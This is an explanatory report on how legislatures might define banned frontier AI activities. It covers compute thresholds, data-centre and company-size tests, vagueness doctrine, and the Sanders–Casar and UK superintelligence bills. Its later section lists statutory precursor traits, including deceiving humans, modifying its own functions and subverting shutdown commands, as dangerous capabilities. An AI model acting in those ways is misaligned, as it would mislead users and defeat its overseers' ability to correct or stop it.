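# Legislators' technical capacity to define prohibited frontier AI activities

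## What a legislature has to settle when it bans an AI activity

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Only a few companies build these models, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each. Since 2023, a growing number of scientists, campaigners and politicians have argued that governments should ban part of this work, and in 2026 lawmakers introduced bills to do so in the US Congress and the UK Parliament. Most of these bills target artificial superintelligence, which is AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. A ban has to define the prohibited activity in words that a company can follow and a court can apply. It is uncertain whether legislators can choose those words well, because the companies may hold much of the knowledge needed to do so.

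### From training run to public release

A ban could apply to any of several stages in a model's development and use. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes how a developer usually starts by training a model on a huge body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Further rounds of training then shape how the model answers and, increasingly, how well it reasons. Once the model works, the company's own staff can use it to write software or help design the next model, sometimes long before anyone outside has seen it. Public release comes last. The company may offer a chatbot, sell other firms access to the model for use in their software, or publish the model's files for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them.

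A law that forbids only release still allows training and internal use. The European Union's AI Act works roughly this way. Its Article 5 prohibits certain practices, such as social scoring and manipulative techniques that cause harm. In a September 2025 essay, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a practising lawyer points out that the article covers selling, deploying and using systems for these practices. A company may still build one in-house. That gap could be serious for frontier models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) expect that dangerous properties, if they appear, will probably appear during training.

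The main American ban bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would apply much earlier in a system's development. It would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a prohibited system, "internally or externally", according to Reason's critical commentary *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Sanders's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate would intervene even earlier by halting the construction of new data centers.

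Many AI laws ban nothing. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required frontier developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm, but it would not have restricted what they could train. Some proposals allow an activity only under certain conditions. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, would bar anyone from deploying an advanced system without complying with a federal testing program. Legisletter's summary of the bill, published under the same title, gives the penalty as at least $1 million for each day of violation. How good a definition has to be depends on which kind of law uses it. If a reporting duty covers the wrong company, that company files unnecessary paperwork, but the same mistake in a criminal ban stops a product or sends someone to prison.

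### The parts of a prohibition

A workable ban has to settle six things: the conduct it forbids, the object of that conduct, the threshold at which the ban covers that object, the state of mind that makes someone guilty, the exceptions, and who decides whether a case meets the definition. The clearest example of all six is the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft for the UK by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* page, the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg supported the drafting.

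The prohibited conduct includes any activity designed to develop a superintelligent system or to "facilitate" its development, as well as deploying or operating one. Such a system is defined as an AI that can seriously damage UK security because it can neutralise, displace or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition depends on the system's power over the state, not its intelligence. The American sponsors, Sanders and Casar, chose a different definition. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, along with systems able to disempower humanity. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as covering AI that "exceeds" human cognition. This difference matters because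 a system that only equals people at most tasks falls under the first wording but not the second.

The UK draft sets its threshold at "material improvement" in certain skills, such as breaking into computer networks or manipulating people. An improvement is material if someone with expertise in evaluating AI would see a meaningful increase. A person is guilty only if they acted with intent or reckless disregard, and the draft presumes a substantial risk wherever a person's work has led to a material improvement in one of the skills. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary code is an excuse, though an individual's defence includes showing that they could not reasonably have known what they were taking part in. A minister sets much of the detail by regulation, and the court decides each case. A convicted individual faces up to life in prison.

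The draft is complete in form, but it leaves its hardest question, how much improvement is too much, to an unnamed expert.

### Rules, standards and fair notice

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. With a rule, such as "Do not exceed 70 miles an hour", the legislature decides in advance what is prohibited, and the police officer only has to read a number. With a standard, such as "Do not drive dangerously", whoever judges the case decides afterwards. Rules are easier to obey but also easier to sidestep. Standards work better in cases the legislature didn't foresee, but they leave people less certain about what is allowed. In AI law, a limit on training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) is a rule, while SB 1047's "reasonable care" is a standard.

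Legislators who favour a ban tend to admire rules from other fields. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer recalled the Warnock committee, which proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos long before the limit constrained research. The committee did not need to foresee the science, because any laboratory could count days however the methods changed. The lawyer's essay similarly appeals to nuclear arms control, citing 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kg over 300 km. The fissile quantities are planning figures for international inspectors, and the missile limit belongs to an informal export-control arrangement, so these are thresholds for enforcement more than the terms of a ban. They also rest on physics that barely changes. Nobody has yet found a quantity in AI that is as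 easy to count and has as stable a meaning.

In the United States, courts hold that a vague criminal law is void because it violates the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. The Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025) explains that ordinary people must be able to understand what a criminal law forbids, and that the law must give police, prosecutors and juries enough guidance that they do not simply follow their own preferences. The Supreme Court considers the second requirement more important. Courts apply the same doctrine less strictly to civil laws.

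Two of the cases bear closely on AI. In *Johnson v. United States*, the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences on the basis of earlier crimes involving conduct that "presents a serious potential risk" of injury to others. The Court found the phrase hopelessly indeterminate, even though some crimes plainly fitted it. In the other case, a court found a ban on substances "substantially similar" to controlled drugs too vague to apply to the defendants, because scientists had no consensus on whether their substance was a chemical analogue.

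The Sanders–Casar bill carries a similar risk. It bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which Reason quotes as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and AI researchers disagree about what could lead there. However, the bill also lists six such characteristics, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that a list might have saved another statute the Court struck down. How much the list helps would depend on whether a court read it as the whole definition or as a set of examples.

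The vagueness doctrine will not invalidate every loosely worded AI ban. Courts presume that Acts of Congress are valid and will read them narrowly to save them. They judge most challenges by the defendant's own conduct, so a company whose activity is clearly prohibited gains little by pointing to doubtful cases elsewhere. Proof of a guilty state of mind can also cure vagueness, because someone who should have known that the conduct was unlawful can hardly complain of a lack of notice. This is a problem for the lawyer's essay, which calls for strict liability, meaning liability without regard to intent. A strict-liability ban gives up that cure, so its definition alone has to give adequate notice. UK courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so the problems with a vague ban would surface later, in individual prosecutions.

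### Four ways a definition fails

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. His example shows the main ways a definition goes wrong.

A rule is *vague* where nobody can say whether it applies. Hart thought every general word had a settled core and a doubtful fringe. "Vehicle" clearly covers a car, for example, but may not cover roller skates. With AI terms, most cases can fall in the doubtful fringe. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models by their potential for "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", then conceded that it was unclear where that line should fall and that their definition was too imprecise for regulation. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so lack of access to the technology does not fully explain the imprecision.

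The rule is *over-inclusive* when it catches conduct that lawmakers never meant to stop, such as an ambulance driving in to reach someone who has collapsed. Reason makes this criticism of the Sanders–Casar bill. One of the six traits the bill lists is the capacity to automate AI research, and the sponsors said in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If so, the bill would outlaw systems already in use. But the sponsors also want to pause advanced AI development, so they may intend that result. Whether a rule is over-inclusive depends on its purpose, which a legislature has to agree on before it turns to any technical question.

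A rule against vehicles is *under-inclusive* if it lets a rider gallop a horse across the lawn, which endangers children about as much. A compute threshold can have the same flaw. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

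Finally, a rule can go *out of date*. When electric scooters and delivery drones arrive in the park, the old wording fits them badly. With AI this can happen within a few years or less. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed computing limit can start to cover ordinary models, while new training methods can let strong models stay under it.

Fixing one of these faults often worsens another. If the park's managers rewrite their rule to ban "motor vehicles with four wheels", it clearly allows roller skates, but it also allows motorcycles. If they add "or anything similar", the rule covers motorcycles, but it is again unclear whether it covers roller skates.

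### The argument against legislators, premise by premise

Set out in full, the case that legislators cannot write these bans well goes as follows.

1. A ban needs a definition that people can obey and courts can apply.
2. Writing such a definition for dangerous frontier work takes frontier know-how: knowledge of how the most capable models are built and how they behave, including what engineers learn by practice and never publish.
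3. That know-how sits mostly in private firms.
4. Legislators cannot get it in a form they can trust.
5. So legislators cannot define the ban well.

Premises 2 to 4 are factual claims about AI companies and legislatures and need their own evidence. Premise 1 is a claim about law and can be challenged on legal grounds.

One objection is that the law constantly uses fuzzy definitions. Murder, for example, depends on what the killer intended, which nobody can observe, yet courts still reach verdicts. The lawyer's essay argues in reply that society can absorb a wrong verdict in a murder trial but could not survive an AGI ban that companies "80% avoided", as multinationals avoid tax. But precise rules can make tax avoidance easier, because they show a company's lawyers exactly how close they may come to the line. Partly for this reason, the UK backs its detailed tax rules with a general anti-abuse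 rule, which is closer to a standard and covers only abusive avoidance schemes. An AI ban might likewise need both a clear threshold and a looser clause to back it up.

The essay also argues that a ban defined by its outcome, such as "AI that could lead to human extinction", cannot take effect until everyone is dead. This seems overstated. Laws against reckless endangerment punish people for creating a risk before anyone is hurt, and the UK draft's "substantial risk" wording does the same. The real weakness of such a definition is that a prosecutor would have to prove to a jury what an untested system could do, and the trial would become a contest between expert witnesses.

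A legislature can write a usable definition of a banned activity without describing the danger it wants to prevent. For example, it could ban the construction of data centers, which building inspectors can recognize. Such a moratorium may be a poor way to prevent superintelligence, and it would certainly stop much that is harmless, but people would be able to obey it. The legislature also does not have to finish the definition before passing the law. A minister or an agency can supply the details later, as long as they do so before the ban takes effect.

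Premise 1 therefore holds only in a weaker form. People must be able to tell, before they act, whether the ban covers what they plan to do. This does not require the legislature to write every word of the definition, or the definition to track the danger closely. A legislature that settles for a crude definition will ban too much or too little, and frontier know-how matters mainly because it could reduce these errors.

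### Attempts so far

- **March 2023.** More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists ask AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months", and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refuse, as a 2026 press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, recalls.
- **September 2024.** California's governor vetoes SB 1047.
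- **29 September 2025.** Hawley introduces his testing bill. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, and Congress Docket notes that the Secretary of Energy could propose another definition for Congress to approve.
- **25 March 2026.** Sanders introduces the data center moratorium in the Senate.
- **2 June 2026.** Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulate a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives, which opens with a title on frontier AI governance.
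- **8 September 2026.** The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduces the UK bill that ControlAI drafted. Such private members' bills very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* observes. The government will not back it but is exploring narrower national-security measures, reports Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.
- **23 September 2026.** Sanders and Casar unveil the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.
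- **November 2026.** Casar calls for a separate "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then do the same.
- **December 2026.** Congress has three further proposals to consider, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026), and none is law.

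## Bans drawn by computing power, data-centre size or company size

A legislature that settles for a crude definition has to choose what to measure. Drafters of AI laws have tried the amount of computation needed to train a model, the size of the data centre, and the size of the company. Each can serve as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the danger the law is meant to address. As with the 14-day limit on embryo research, the appeal is that a court can check a number without ruling on whether an AI system is dangerous.

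SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, requires a yearly review of its definitions. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the reviewers must aim for definitions that developers can apply before training starts, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Training compute meets the first aim well, but it is less simple than it looks, and outsiders can usually verify it only roughly.

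### Counting a training run

For the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, engineers use a short estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the total number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

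Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of text:

C = 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This amount of compute is above the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act and below the 10^26 threshold in most American texts. To cross the American threshold, the developer would have to train the same model on about 83 trillion tokens. The developer knows the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) before training starts, because they determine how many chips it has to book and for how long.

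An outsider can estimate the computation used in a training run from the hardware. Suppose a company runs 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that capacity. Together the chips would perform about 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations in a little under four months. A cloud provider could estimate its customers' training runs this way, but only to within a factor of a few.

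In the formula, N has to count only the active parameters, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. The formula doesn't cover reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and is rewarded for the good ones. Much of the computing in that stage goes into producing the attempts, and companies seldom publish how many they use.

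An operation is also not a fixed amount of work. Chips can multiply numbers stored in 16 bits or, faster but less exactly, in 8 bits. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips run 8-bit arithmetic 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit. Under the American texts, each operation counts as one at either precision. Two companies could therefore use the same machines for the same number of weeks and report totals that differ by a factor of four.

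### What the statutes count

The laws that now use these thresholds don't ban training above them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. But a ban with the same wording would cover the same models, so these laws still show how well the wording works. A proposed treaty on superintelligence would ban training above a compute threshold.

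President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI introduced the 10^26 figure to American policy by requiring companies to report on models above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the figure.

New York began with a more elaborate definition than California's. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the RAISE Act at first required a model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. It separately covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one or its outputs, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The governor signed that version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)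 reports that the amendment replaced the spending test for companies with a revenue test. The Act's definition of a frontier model, as given in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, now follows California's.

The bill text published by the Illinois General Assembly also uses almost the same words. The governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of its duties start only in 2028.

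| Text | Compute line | What counts toward the total | Company test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | First training run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Over $500 million in revenue the year before, for the heavier duties |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | Over 10^26 and over $100 million in computing cost, or a distilled model costing over $5 million | Operations and money | Over $100 million in total computing costs |
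| New York RAISE Act, amended | Over 10^26 | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois law | Over 10^26 | As in California | Over $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25, as a presumption | All training before release, including the making of synthetic data | None |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Over 10^26 | No list | None |

The wording of a computing-power threshold matters as much as the number. Under SB 53, a person becomes a "frontier developer" by starting to train a frontier model, and the test includes computing power that the person "intends to use", so a company can tell on the first day of a run whether it is covered. The definition also seems to exclude a small firm that adjusts someone else's frontier model. The adjusted model is still a frontier model, because the computing power from the original run counts, but the small firm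 hasn't itself used that much.

The American definitions are less clear about computing outside the training run itself. They don't mention failed runs, small experiments, or the computing that one model uses to write training text for another. The EU Act's recitals count the computing used to generate this synthetic data. Suppose a company uses 4 × 10^25 operations to generate practice problems and 7 × 10^25 to train on them. The European total is 1.1 × 10^26, but the company's lawyers could argue that the American total is only 7 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. Under a criminal ban, the defendant would ask the court to resolve the doubt in its favor, as American courts often do.

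The EU also relies less on its threshold than the American drafters do. A model that passes 10^25 is only presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". The provider can argue that its model lacks them, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as test results or the number of users. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill doesn't allow such adjustments for individual models.

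### A fixed line ages in two directions

Better training methods reduce the computing power needed to build strong models, so these models can quickly fall below a fixed threshold. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (December 2025) put scores from many tests on one scale and estimated that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. It would fall below the European threshold of 10^25 after about fifteen months.

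As computing gets cheaper, more developers exceed the computing-power threshold. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls this "scope creep" and presents the yearly review in SB 53 as the remedy.

Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the law's purpose. A legislature that wants to monitor the leading developers should raise it as their training runs grow. One that wants to keep a dangerous ability out of everyone's hands has to lower it, because the ability is no safer once more people can afford it. SB 53 has the first aim, and its reviewers must keep the definition on models "at the frontier". Most bans would have the second aim, so a legislature can't copy a reporting law's threshold, or the method for updating it, into a ban unchanged.

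A statute could divide its threshold by six every year without any expert's help, but the ban would soon cover ordinary products from ordinary companies. A threshold that started at 10^26 would fall below 8 × 10^22 after four years, and the European Commission's guidelines use 10^23 as a sign that something is a general-purpose model. Covering those products would be correct if they really had the banned ability, but the law would then be very different from the one the legislature passed.

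The sixfold estimate may also be too high for small developers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help more at larger scales. In an example with invented numbers, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If much of recent progress is like this, a developer training at 2.8 × 10^24 wouldn't get the full benefit of methods the leaders developed for much larger runs. The line would still go out of date, but more slowly than the simple division suggests.

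### The 2026 Claude models and the American line

Until late 2026 this was mostly a worry about the future. Then Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN.

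A ban on training above 10^26 operations would therefore not have covered most of that year's Claude models, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not have required federal testing for them. The EU's threshold would cover any model between 10^25 and 10^26. Kaplan also wrote that many of the models used considerably less than 10^26, so a few might be close to the EU threshold, but the Commission could designate them even if they fell below it.

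The state laws bind Anthropic as a company if it has trained even one model above the 10^26 threshold. Nesov thinks its largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably passed it, and Kaplan's statement doesn't rule that out. If they did, Anthropic would need a safety framework. But some duties, such as the transparency report on a new release, apply to each frontier model separately, so they wouldn't cover a model below the threshold. A company whose models all stayed below it would have no duties under these laws, however large its revenue.

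The state definitions count the computing power used in both the original training run and later modifications, so the total for a release that continues training an older model includes the older model's training. Nesov suspects that both Anthropic and OpenAI build new releases this way. If Kaplan counted only the new training for each release, some of the models could be over the legal threshold after all.

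Distillation could shift the result in the other direction. A small model that learns from a very large one gets some of its ability, but the wording that the three states now share doesn't clearly count the computing power used to train the large model toward the small model's total. New York's first definition explicitly covered this case, but the state dropped that clause when it adopted California's wording.

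Kaplan's figure also shows how little outsiders knew. Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had criticized a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said it was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 used to train leading models. He may be right about some companies' models, but he was off by more than a factor of ten for most of the 2026 Claude models. Nesov, who makes such estimates in far more detail, had guessed about 3 × 10^26 for the Claude Opus 4 models and then had to rework his assumptions. The legislators who chose 10^26 had even less information. Training compute is the easiest property of a frontier model to define, yet lawmakers couldn't tell what their threshold covered until a company volunteered a number.

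Sacks objected mainly to the cost, arguing that a low compute threshold would burden smaller developers and help the largest laboratories. That is a fair objection to using a threshold of 10^25 alone, but adding a company-size test would largely address it.

### Governance misspecification

In *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (2024), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI call such rules "misspecified" when the proxy in their text stops serving the purpose behind them. They borrow the term from AI research, where a misspecified goal is one that a system can score well on without doing what its designers wanted. Careless drafting or an unforeseen change in technology can cause this mismatch in a legal rule.

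The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American copyright law, made manufacturers of digital audio recorders pay royalties and build in limits on copying. Congress was thinking of tape decks and similar machines. In 1998 the electronics company Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a portable player that took MP3 files from a computer, and record companies sued. A federal appeals court held in 1999 that the Rio fell outside the Act, largely because a computer's hard drive holds much besides music and so wasn't the kind of recording the Act described. The definition was precise enough for the court to apply, but it no longer covered the way people copied music.

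Legislators who set a compute threshold assume that more training operations make a model more capable, and that a more capable model is more dangerous. Better training methods weaken the first assumption. So does letting a model reason for longer when it answers a question, because that adds capability without adding to the training total. The strength of the second assumption varies by field. Biden's order accounted for this by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than its general threshold, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

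SB 53 already has a problem by this standard. Its definition is meant to cover models at the frontier, but Anthropic has said that some models that advanced the frontier were below the threshold. The damage is limited while the law requires only paperwork, and the state can correct the threshold.

A ban would give companies a stronger reason to get around a computing threshold than a reporting rule does. Few companies would redesign a training run to avoid filing a report, but if crossing the threshold were a crime, a company's survival could depend on getting the same ability with fewer operations. Efficiency might therefore improve faster under a ban than the sixfold yearly gain measured without one. But computing is already among the largest costs of an AI company, so companies have been trying hard to use less of it for years, and it isn't clear how much a ban would add to that incentive.

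Defenders of compute thresholds usually say they should serve only as a first filter. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute can identify models that deserve a closer look, but shouldn't by itself determine which precautions a company must take. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts prepared for the governor, similarly finds compute the most attractive of the measures based on cost, but best in combination with others. This is sensible advice for a regulator that has a second stage of tests, but it is less helpful for drafting a ban, which has to say what happens to a model that the filter catches. If the ban forbids anyone to train such a model, the compute threshold alone defines what is prohibited.

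Still, a compute threshold could work as a ban if the legislature set it well below what dangerous systems currently need and accepted that it would stop a great deal of harmless work. It would then still cover dangerous systems after several years of improvements in methods. Legislators would have to decide whether the harmless work was worth giving up, which they are as able to judge as anyone.

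### Counting buildings

Sanders's Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214, defines its target by a facility's physical features rather than the models inside it, so inspectors can apply it without counting operations or having expertise in frontier AI. A data center takes a year or more to build and needs permits and a large electricity connection, so local officials know about it long before anyone trains a model there.

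The size of a data centre is only a weak guide to what happens in it, however. Under a ban on new sites that draw more than 20 megawatts, a site just below the limit could hold about 14,000 H100 chips, allowing 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the cooling and networking. At 40% utilisation, they would perform 10^25 operations in about three weeks and 10^26 in about seven months. Newer chips would be faster on the same electricity, so a fixed limit in megawatts would allow more computing every year. A company could also build several smaller sites and link them, so the law would need a rule for adding up sites under common ownership.

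A freeze on construction would also leave existing data centers running. Their owners could install newer chips unless the law covered upgrades, and their engineers could keep improving training methods on the machines they had. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in ability, which suggests that progress would continue for some time without new data centers. But he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers need it to find better algorithms. A construction ban would probably slow progress without stopping it, though nobody can say by how much.

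The definition is also over-inclusive, at least as a measure against superintelligence. The same data centre can train a new model, answer questions for users of an old one, or screen molecules for a drug company, and its owner can switch between these uses in an afternoon. A ban on construction stops all three. A legislature could try to exempt harmless uses, but inspectors would then have to know what the chips were doing, which would remove the main advantage of the physical definition.

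These faults matter most if the only concern is superintelligence, but supporters of the moratorium also object to data centers' effects on electricity bills and nearby communities. For those purposes, the building is a direct target rather than a proxy, because it uses the power. If the aim is to protect household electricity bills, a limit in megawatts is about as well specified as a legal rule can be. But when legislators vote for one definition with several purposes in mind, it may serve one well and barely affect another.

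### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies rather than individual models. In their 2025 paper, they argue that much of the risk comes from how a developer operates as a whole: what it does with models before release, how it protects its research secrets, and how it combines several systems. A law that applies only when a single model crosses a threshold can miss all of this. They suggest spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. Accountants can measure that spending, and a company remains covered even if it finds a more efficient training method.

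Existing state laws partly rely on company size. SB 53 places its heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", which must have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the total, so a company can't escape the duties by splitting itself up. An earlier version set the figure at $100 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The developer must also exceed the law's compute threshold, so a company that falls below either threshold avoids the heavier duties.

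Revenue is a particularly awkward measure for a ban on superintelligence. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. Its only stated aim was to build a safe superintelligence, but a ban limited to companies with $500 million in revenue would have exempted it.

Other drafters have tried to close this gap with more measures. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists valuation, capital raised, research spending, revenue, training compute and number of employees, and adds a separate requirement about what the company's systems can do. Its $1 billion threshold for capital raised would cover a start-up with no sales. However, the $10 billion valuation test applies only where AI makes up a "substantial portion" of the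 company's value or operations, which reintroduces the vague wording that numerical thresholds are meant to avoid.

California's SB 27, introduced on 8 December 2026, is closer to what Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that it covers a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past twelve months, including computing and staff pay, and has trained at least one model above 10^25 operations. The compute threshold only has to separate AI developers from other big spenders, and a company that has crossed it once still meets it when its later models need less compute. Anthropic's models below 10^26 operations would therefore cause no difficulty for this definition. The spending test is more likely to be the weak point,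 because a company with several businesses has some freedom to decide which of its spending counts as frontier research.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is more skeptical and advises against generic thresholds based on the developer. The number of employees, for example, is a poor guide to a company's AI work, because a small team can build a powerful model and a huge retailer may build none. Spending on frontier research largely avoids this problem, but a threshold based on it could still miss small developers who catch up. New York's first definition paired 10^26 operations with $100 million in computing costs. If the price of an operation stayed the same and efficiency rose sixfold a year, the computing for an equally capable model would cost about $2.8 million after two years. Davidson's point about scale suggests that the real figure would be higher, but many companies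 could pay even several times that amount, and none would need to spend $1 billion a year.

A reporting duty can exempt small developers and still give the state most of the information it wants, but a ban on something that could kill people can't sensibly exempt anyone who does it cheaply. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, which would widen coverage but lose the simplicity of a size test.

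A company test also can't define a banned activity by itself, because it only identifies who must obey the law. SB 27 pairs its test with limits on how a company uses its computers and models. The Sanders–Casar bill and the UK draft instead try to describe the forbidden system, which requires language about what an AI can do.

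## Bans drawn by what a system can do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, would ban any system that meets either of its two definitions of superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports both definitions from the introduced text. The first covers any system that outperforms people in most fields or at most mental tasks. The second covers any system that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

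The one-page summary from Sanders and Casar is broader. It covers systems that "can easily be modified" to reach the human level, and requires that level across "a broad range" of tasks rather than most of them. Its wording closely follows the sponsors' announcement of 3 September, so it probably reflects an earlier draft.

These small edits change which systems are illegal. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that equals people at most mental work. A prosecutor could use that remark as evidence under a ban on systems that "match" human performance, but it would prove little under a ban on systems that exceed it.

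Drafters of either version must also decide which humans to compare the system with and how to count tasks. A model may draft contracts better than the average adult but worse than a good contract lawyer, and "human cognitive performance" could mean either. Drafters could borrow a list of tasks, such as the US Labor Department's database of nearly a thousand occupations and the tasks in each, and ban systems that outperform the typical worker on more than half of the tasks that need no physical labor. This test would be crude, but writing it would take more knowledge of jobs than of AI, and two examiners could apply it and get similar answers.

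### Conduct, state of mind and penalties

The bill forbids developing, possessing, funding or deploying a banned system. The bans on development and deployment mostly affect AI companies, but those on possession and funding reach much further. A cloud provider that stores a model's files arguably possesses them, as does a student who has downloaded them. An investor who buys new shares in an AI company helps to fund its models.

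The required state of mind limits this reach. Reason notes that the criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The student who never suspected anything would be safe, but a chief scientist could be convicted for carrying on after reading a worrying test report. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution.

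The bill would also pause work on "advanced" systems, which Stan reports are those trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

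### The six precursor characteristics

The ban on precursor characteristics, which falls between the permanent ban on superintelligence and the temporary pause, would affect the most systems. The first characteristic, as Reason quotes it, is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is hacking into computers. Roll Call lists three more: deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions, and giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The sixth appears to be subverting shutdown commands, which the sponsors' summaries name as a dangerous ability.

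One trait is enough to make a system illegal. Read literally, each could describe software that has nothing to do with superintelligence.

| Trait | Ordinary software that might have it |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | A tool that searches for the best training settings for another model |
| Hacking into computers | A scanner that a security firm uses to attack its clients' networks with their permission |
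| Uplift for weapons design | A drug-discovery program that predicts which molecules are toxic |
| Deceiving humans | A poker program that bluffs |
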